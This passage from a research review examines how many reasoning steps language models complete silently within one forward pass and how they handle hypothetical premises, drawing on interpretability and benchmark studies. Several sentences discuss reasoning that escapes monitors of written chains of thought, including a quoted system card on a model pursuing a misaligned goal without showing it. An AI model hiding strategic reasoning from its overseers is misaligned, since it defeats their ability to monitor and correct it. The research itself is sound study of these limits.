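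The researchers also tested whether these results depended on using the lens to find the middle answer. For each middle answer, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then split the resulting vector into a part made from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the final answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values. The next step therefore seems to rely mainly on the small part of the activation closest to words the model could say.

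Opus 4.5 went through two intermediate results on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In the lens, 21 ranked highest about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at around 79%, and 49, the answer, only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these depths mattered to the calculation. But all three numbers began to rise in the lens together, so the network may have been working on later steps before finishing earlier ones.

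The model can also do arithmetic silently while it writes something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number was useful for copying the sentence.

### One change, several answers

If the model can use the middle answer for many purposes, changing it should affect every question that depends on it. The researchers tested this with prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in the same way each time, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

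The full experiment used countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries, and failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

The France example is weaker evidence of a latent step than the spider example because "France" is in the prompt, so the swap resembles editing the question. Another experiment avoids this problem by using passages whose language the prompt doesn't name. In one case, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in that language, the word for "hello" and the currency used before the euro. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed "García Márquez" to "Hugo", "Hola" to "Bonjour" and "Peseta" to "Franc".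 When the task was to continue the passage, the same swap had no effect and the model kept writing in Spanish.

The model therefore uses the name of the language when it has to look something up, but it can write in the language without depending on that name. Similar questions about eight passages gave the same pattern on nearly every trial.

In another example, the middle step was a decision. The prompt contained a list of earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch, and answer with one letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice in both. But the prompt stated the last outcome, so the model didn't have to predict where either option would lead.

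### How many steps recent models manage

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt measured how often models answer chained questions without writing any reasoning first. One example has the model add 1900 to the atomic number of gold, then give the birth year of the woman who won the Best Actress Oscar for a film released in that year. Gold's atomic number is 79, so the year is 1979. The winner was Sally Field, who was born in 1946.

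He designed the questions to make shortcuts difficult. Always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, and the linked facts have little to do with each other. He also tried to avoid descriptions so familiar that they work as names. For example, "the 17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson, so a model may not need a separate lookup to identify him.

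Greenblatt also tested filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The results for two models released in 2025 were:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 got 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Newer models weren't always better, since Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4.5.

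The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt instead began the answer for the model and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup may have lowered the model's score. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text that the service didn't return, which would make the score too high.

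Scores also depended on which facts the questions used. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. A model's score on these questions therefore doesn't establish a fixed number of steps that it can perform on any subject.

Filler tokens are part of the prompt, so they can't help by making the chain longer. They give the network more positions at which to attempt the lookups, and perhaps more chances to have the right fact available at the right depth. Repeating the question helped about as much. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of filler, which the wording of the instruction alone wouldn't obviously explain, though mentioning extra space for thinking might also prompt a more careful answer.

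### Steps in parallel and steps in a row

Another of Greenblatt's comparisons distinguishes the effect of the number of facts from that of the length of the chain. In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. A model can look up 92 and 76 at the same time, so only the addition has to come afterward. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

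Gao's harder question is which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to compute the sum, 82, before it can identify the element, lead. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% of the time without it. Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

On a larger set of sums like the first question, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when the prompt repeated the question five times. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its score fell to 7.3%. Gemini's fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets don't use exactly the same facts, and recalling an element from its atomic number may be harder than the reverse. Still, such large drops suggest that adding a dependent step can reduce a model's accuracy far more than having it look up a second fact in parallel.

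A further test suggests that depth isn't the only obstacle. Greenblatt put tables in the prompt that listed the possible answers for each hop, so Opus 4.5 could match entries without recalling facts. With repeated questions and tables, it answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Its layers can therefore do at least four dependent lookups in this form. It fails at far fewer hops on ordinary questions, probably because it must also retrieve each fact from its weights, and the layers that hold the next fact may come before the layer where it finishes the previous hop. GPT-5.4's partial success on path-star graphs of depth seven also relied on lookups in the prompt rather than recalled facts.

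These tests cover models released up to late 2025, and newer models may do better. monkfrom.earth's *Claude mythos system card* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as describing "substantially stronger single-forward-pass reasoning". According to the card, this makes it more plausible that a model could think strategically towards a misaligned goal without showing it in its written reasoning. The quoted passage gives no figure for the improvement.

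A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also scores higher on Anthropic's index of general capabilities. According to the system card, quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the pace of improvement has increased. But a model could score higher because it reasons better in writing, so we can't infer from the index how many silent steps it can complete.

### How writing gets around the limit

If a model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the second hop becomes an ordinary question about Lennon. His name is now a token, so it enters the next pass at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers to retrieve his wife's name. Back-patching has a similar effect because it returns a late result to an earlier layer, but the experimenter has to choose the layers. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning, which requires no such choice, to be far more effective if the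 only aim is to answer correctly.

If the model writes $T$ tokens before its answer, a chain of dependent steps can pass through as many as

$$L(T+1)$$

layers. The limit thus grows with the length of the text, and a problem that needs more steps than one pass allows can continue over many passes. In practice, the available length and the model's mistakes still restrict what it can solve. The model must also write something that depends on the result it needs to carry forward. If it writes "Lennon", the next pass can start from him, but if it counts from 1 to 300, the numbers would be the same for any performer.

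When a calculation is too long for one forward pass, the model has to write some of its intermediate results into the text. A monitor could read them there, though they may not be in a form it would recognise. But a model can already do three linked lookups in a single pass and write only the answer.

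## When the premise is hypothetical

To compare two replies silently, a model would have to suppose that it had given each one and work out what would follow. Neither supposition appears in the text. A model might therefore judge its actual situation well and an imagined one badly. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. A forward pass works on the context as given, so anything in the prompt can influence every layer.
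2. A supposition that the model forms partway through the pass can influence only the layers that remain.
3. Working out what follows from the supposition takes knowledge that may sit in layers the pass has already gone through.
4. What the model learned in training pulls it back towards the actual facts.

The first three premises concern the order of the layers, and they pose no problem for a supposition in the prompt. "Suppose Paris were in Italy" goes through the same layers as a true sentence about Paris. Learned facts could interfere in either case. Most studies of hypotheticals record only whether the final answer is right, so telling which premise a failure supports takes some care.

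### Three kinds of hypothetical

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for quite different tasks. One is the stated hypothetical, in which the prompt contains the supposition. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

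In a constructed hypothetical, the model has to supply the supposition itself. Before telling a user that her business plan will fail, it might suppose that it had said so and predict that she would stop listening. Claim 4 requires suppositions of this kind. (Counterfactual reflection training, despite its name, doesn't test them.)

A counterfactual in the sense of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation, starts from something that happened and asks how it would have gone if one thing had been different. Answering takes three steps: infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, change the one thing, and recompute the result. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, test these steps with short programs. One program takes an input $x$ and a hidden whole number $r$ between 2 and 8:

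- If $x$ is above 15 and $r$ is below 5, it returns $x + r$.
- If $x$ is above 15 and $r$ is 5 or more, it returns $r \times x$.
- If $x$ is 15 or less, it returns $r - x$.

Suppose that $x$ was 20 and the program returned 23. What would it have returned if $x$ had been 10, with the same $r$?

1. Infer: $20 + r = 23$ gives $r = 3$, which is below 5 as the rule requires. The multiplication rule would need $20r = 23$, which no whole number satisfies.
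2. Change: set $x$ to 10 and keep $r = 3$.
3. Recompute: 10 is not above 15, so the program returns $3 - 10 = -7$.

The first run matters because it reveals $r$. Running the program again with $x = 10$ would not be enough, because it could draw a different $r$, such as 6, which would give $-4$. If the question stated that $r$ was 3, the model could skip the first step, and the question would no longer be a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

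The observed result may also fit more than one possibility. If the program returned only the remainder after division by 7, the first run would give 2, which fits both $r = 3$ (from 23) and $r = 5$ (from 100). With $x = 30$ instead, the result would be 5 or 3, and a complete answer must include both. Vashishtha and colleagues use remainders to create this kind of ambiguity, and they count an answer as an exact match only if it contains every valid value.

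### Familiar tasks under altered rules

The best-known early tests used stated hypotheticals. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 11 tasks in their usual form and again with a changed rule. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, 35 + 48 is 83, but in base 9, where each place counts nines instead of tens, it is 84. In the chess task, the model had to decide whether a four-move opening was legal, either from the normal starting position or with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers ran each task with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step." These are some of the results for GPT-4:

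| Task and change | Usual, no instruction | Changed, no instruction | Usual, step by step | Changed, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 100% | 23.4% | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Addition in base 8 | 100% | 82.3% | 98.2% | 60.2% |
| Chess with knights and bishops swapped | 73.8% | 50.0% | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| SET card game with one rule inverted | 100% | 21.0% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Logic with premises against common sense | 93.8% | 74.1% | 98.8% | 82.7% |
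| Placing objects with the compass turned 180° | 79.0% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-4 did little better on the chess questions than guessing, which would get half of them right, so it had almost no ability to apply the swapped position. But it always answered correctly when the researchers asked where the knights and bishops now stood, and it named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. In these tasks, it usually understood the new rule but failed to use it.

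The order of the layers doesn't explain this pattern well. The prompt states the base in the same way whether it is 8 or 9, but GPT-4 was far better in base 8. Wu and colleagues attribute this to base 8 being more common in text. Step-by-step reasoning didn't close the gap either. It helped a good deal with the card game and hardly at all with chess, and it made addition in base 8 worse. Worked examples did more for addition. With 16 in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%, so it could do most of these additions once it had seen how.

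Some of the changed tasks may be harder than the originals. Wu and colleagues also asked models for notes from well-known melodies in unfamiliar keys. A musician might first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. The researchers suspect that people would cope with such changes given enough time, but didn't test this.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested both people and GPT models on letter puzzles, some of which used alphabets with letters swapped around. In an alphabet that begins a, u, c, d, e, for example, the string "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". Across all the alphabets, people gave the expected answer 75.3% of the time, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about as well with a shuffled alphabet as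 with the normal one, but the models did worse. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, so it could follow the new order.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models' real weakness was counting. A model has to know each letter's position to find the letter two places further on in an unfamiliar alphabet. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people. However, the researchers had told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out long reasoning, so the improvement might have come from the writing as much as from the counting. Either way, GPT-4 could solve the analogies when it could write out some of the work.

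The reply that people also do worse on unfamiliar variants is partly right. Webb and colleagues found that people made more mistakes when the pattern skipped a letter. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that people and models both did poorly on more complex letter puzzles, whether or not the alphabet was normal. But in a puzzle with a grid of numbers, moving the blank from its usual corner sharply lowered the models' scores and left people's unchanged, a difference that people's mistakes can't explain. All of these experiments used models from before 2025, and the follow-up didn't test written reasoning or models trained for it.

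### Premises that contradict learned facts

A new number base is unfamiliar, but it doesn't contradict anything the model believes. Yamin and colleagues tested the pull of learned facts more directly by asking models to assume that one event causes another. The model then had to say whether a cause would have a certain effect, so guessing would be right half the time. They varied how the assumption related to what the model already knew:

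| The assumption | Example | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with it | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds to it | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts it | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High |

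These ranges cover GPT-4o with and without chain of thought, and GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model that reasons in writing before it answers. When the assumption contradicted what the models knew, accuracy fell to near chance for all of them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples helped little. If the main problem were that the assumption arrived too late in the forward pass, writing it out should have helped. The result is therefore evidence that learned facts bias the answers regardless of the order of the layers.

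The questions are not always clear, though. A language model generated the chains of events, and someone could accept that rain makes deserts expand but still doubt that rain would help cacti. The prompt also asks whether one event "logically" causes another, so a model might reasonably answer about the real world.

Yamin and colleagues suggest that part of the pull comes from post-training, which rewards models for keeping to the facts. That training is useful because a user who builds a false assumption into a question usually needs a correction. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures how accurately models handle such questions. On scientific claims, turning reasoning on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score from 70.5% to 74.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 75.1% to 77.6%. These gains are small, and the task is nearly the reverse of a hypothetical,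 since the model has to resist a false premise instead of adopting it. No one seems to have compared the same 2026 model with its reasoning on and off on hypothetical questions yet.

Smaller models show the same kind of drop. When *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) replaced true rules with false ones, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The paper calls this "definitive evidence" that the models recite what they know, which seems too strong. If the false rules change the answers, a model that only recited would get hardly any right, so 41.2% suggests that the larger model applied the new rules some of the time.

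### Learning when to override a fact

To study the conflict without the influence of later training, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts. After the transformers learned to answer questions that combine two facts, the researchers fine-tuned them on questions that came with a supposition. The supposition could change the first fact, change the second, or be irrelevant to the question, as in "If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?"

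The fine-tuned models soon learned to repeat whatever the supposition named. This works whenever the supposition changes the second fact, because the answer is then in the prompt, but the models never did well when the supposition was irrelevant. They accepted suppositions too readily, which is the opposite fault from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers could fine-tune the same kind of model to write out its intermediate steps with 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning had not simply damaged the models' memory.

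But when the researchers included suppositions from the start of training, accuracy approached 100% on every kind of question, and it rose faster when a special token marked the suppositions. These networks answered directly, so a transformer can learn to set a stored fact aside within a forward pass, and to do so only when the supposition is relevant. Training can therefore keep learned facts from interfering with hypothetical reasoning, at least for two-step questions about a small invented world.

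*Better Think Thrice* (2026) also places the cause in training. Let $T = 0$ stand for the factual version of a question, $T = 1$ for the version with a changed premise, $Z$ for the rest of the question and $Y$ for the outcome. According to the paper, a model learns only from

$$P(Y \mid T = 0, Z)$$

and then has to answer questions with $T = 1$, whose outcomes nobody observes. Taken literally, this can't be right for models trained on ordinary text, which is full of fiction, thought experiments and exam questions that begin with "suppose". But such text seldom changes one well-known fact and then carefully works through the effects, so models may still get little practice.

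It is less certain how a model resolves the conflict internally. Some attention heads seem to help the model give a learned fact instead of repeating a false statement in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines whether these heads suppress false statements in particular or copying from the prompt in general. To test this, the paper replaces the false statement with a true one and strengthens the heads. If the heads suppress only falsehoods, the model should still repeat the true statement, but if they suppress all copying, it should do worse. In the second case, the heads wouldn't be detecting a conflict.

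The same paper identifies a weakness in the data. In 62.3% of the sentences, the subject contains the correct answer, as "Microsoft Office" contains the name of the company that makes it. A model could get these right by copying part of the subject, even if it had not stored the fact.

### Which step fails

In the program tests, Vashishtha and colleagues paired each counterfactual question with a version that reveals the hidden number. The model still has to change $x$ and recompute, but it no longer has to infer $r$. They report that accuracy was 25% to 40% lower on the counterfactual versions for models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both released in 2025. The percentages of exact matches on the counterfactual versions were:

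| Model | Short program | Longer program | Three hidden numbers | Program with a while loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

The paper states that reasoning models get fewer than half of these questions right, but o4-mini falls below half only with three hidden numbers. The gap between GPT-4o and o4-mini suggests that training a model to reason at length helps, though the two also differ in other ways.

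Since the paired questions differ only in whether the model knows $r$, most of the drop must come from the inferring step, or from the extra work when several values fit. The models' written reasoning supports this. Some assumed an arbitrary value for the hidden number because the problem looked too complex, and others got lost in unnecessary cases. The researchers also count trying every possible value as a failure, but in the example above that would be slow but sound, since only seven values are possible.

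o4-mini graded how well each written solution followed the three steps and, separately, how accurately it computed. Larger Qwen2.5 models computed more accurately but did not follow the steps more faithfully. In three of the four tasks, the model with 7 billion parameters got a higher grade for following the steps than the one with 32 billion.

Training on a stronger model's written solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on short programs from 13.9% to 59.0%, but its score on while loops fell from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised the two scores to 67.8% and 8.1%. It also improved the model's answers to word problems with a hidden quantity, although the training had contained only code. The model seems to have learned something more general than the form of the examples, but 8.1% on while loops is still very low.

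Other researchers find the difficulty in a later step. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) divides the task into identifying the variables, working out which affects which, identifying the change, and predicting the outcome. On questions about images, models could identify the change correctly but still fail to predict its effects. The two findings are compatible because a program shows how to recompute the outcome but leaves a number hidden, whereas a picture doesn't show how one change leads to another.

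More recent models also have trouble with consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on open-ended what-if questions. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. Opus 4.7 had a reported rate of 30.3% for an error called premise drift and 60.6% for causal gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 38.8% and 61.9%. If these names describe the errors accurately, the models left out a causal step more often than they departed from the premise. All six did better on scientific and technical questions, where the mechanisms are more stable. But without equally open-ended questions about real events for comparison, we can't tell from these scores how much of the difficulty comes from the premise being hypothetical.

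None of this means that a transformer can't perform the three steps in its activations. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied a much simpler task in which an outcome depends on an input $x$ and some hidden noise $u$. In its simplest form,

$$y = \beta x + u$$

To predict the outcome for a different input $x'$ after observing $x$ and $y$, the network has to infer the noise $u = y - \beta x$ and then compute $y' = \beta x' + u$. With $\beta = 2$, $x = 3$ and $y = 7$, the noise is 1, so an input of 5 would have given 11. Miller and colleagues found that transformers can learn this, and that attention and depth affect how well they do it. Regression networks of this kind normally output the prediction directly, so they can't write out the noise first.

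### Suppositions the model forms itself

The order of the layers matters most for suppositions that are not in the prompt, but it can also affect a stated one. In the question about the Eiffel Tower, the supposition mentions only Paris, so the model has to retrieve the tower's city before it can use the supposition. If "Paris" becomes available in layer 15 of 40, attention can still reach "Italy" from layer 16 on, because the words of the prompt have activations at every layer, and the model can answer "Italy". A question about the language on the tower's signs is harder, because the model has to look up the language of Italy after it has connected the tower with Italy, and the layers that hold this fact might come before layer 16.

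This is the same "too late" problem that Biran and colleagues found in two-hop questions. The problem is worse when the model forms the supposition itself, because "Italy" would then also be available only above the layer where it formed, even at later tokens. Yamin and colleagues' experiments with small transformers don't show how much this hurts performance, because the models could answer questions like the one about the tower by copying the last word of the supposition.

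The swap of "France" for "China" in Claude suggests that the remaining layers are often enough for at least one lookup. But the swap removes the actual country and leaves only the supposed one. A model that compares replies has to represent both its real situation and a hypothetical one without mixing them up. The experimenters also supplied the new concept, so the swap doesn't show that a model would form one on its own.

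The chess network Leela comes closer to forming a supposition, since its choice of move seems to depend on what a piece could do after a future move that its input doesn't mention. A forward pass can therefore form a supposition and use it, at least in a network that learned from the results of search. The layer-order argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that forming a supposition uses up some of the layers, so the model can follow the consequences for fewer steps.

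One could test this by having a model answer questions about two versions of the same supposition without writing out its reasoning. One version would place Paris in Italy, and the other would place it in the country that won the 2006 men's football World Cup, which was Italy. The second version requires an extra lookup, so its accuracy should be somewhat lower. If accuracy fell by more than it does when the same lookup is added to a question about real facts, the late formation of the supposition would itself be reducing accuracy.

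A model avoids this problem by writing the supposition down, because the hypothetical is then stated in the text and the model doesn't have to construct it. Writing down the middle answer of a two-hop question helps in the same way. But the model may still fail to treat what it has written as true, as GPT-5 did with assumptions that contradicted its knowledge.

That danger is probably smaller when a model considers its own possible replies. "Suppose I tell her that the plan will fail" contradicts nothing the model has learned, because the reply hasn't happened yet. The closest case in Yamin and colleagues' experiment is an assumption that adds something new, on which the models scored 60% to 75%. Those scores may be a poor guide, because the experiment includes unlikely links, such as rain making a child eat vegetables, whereas text contains many examples of how people react to bad news.
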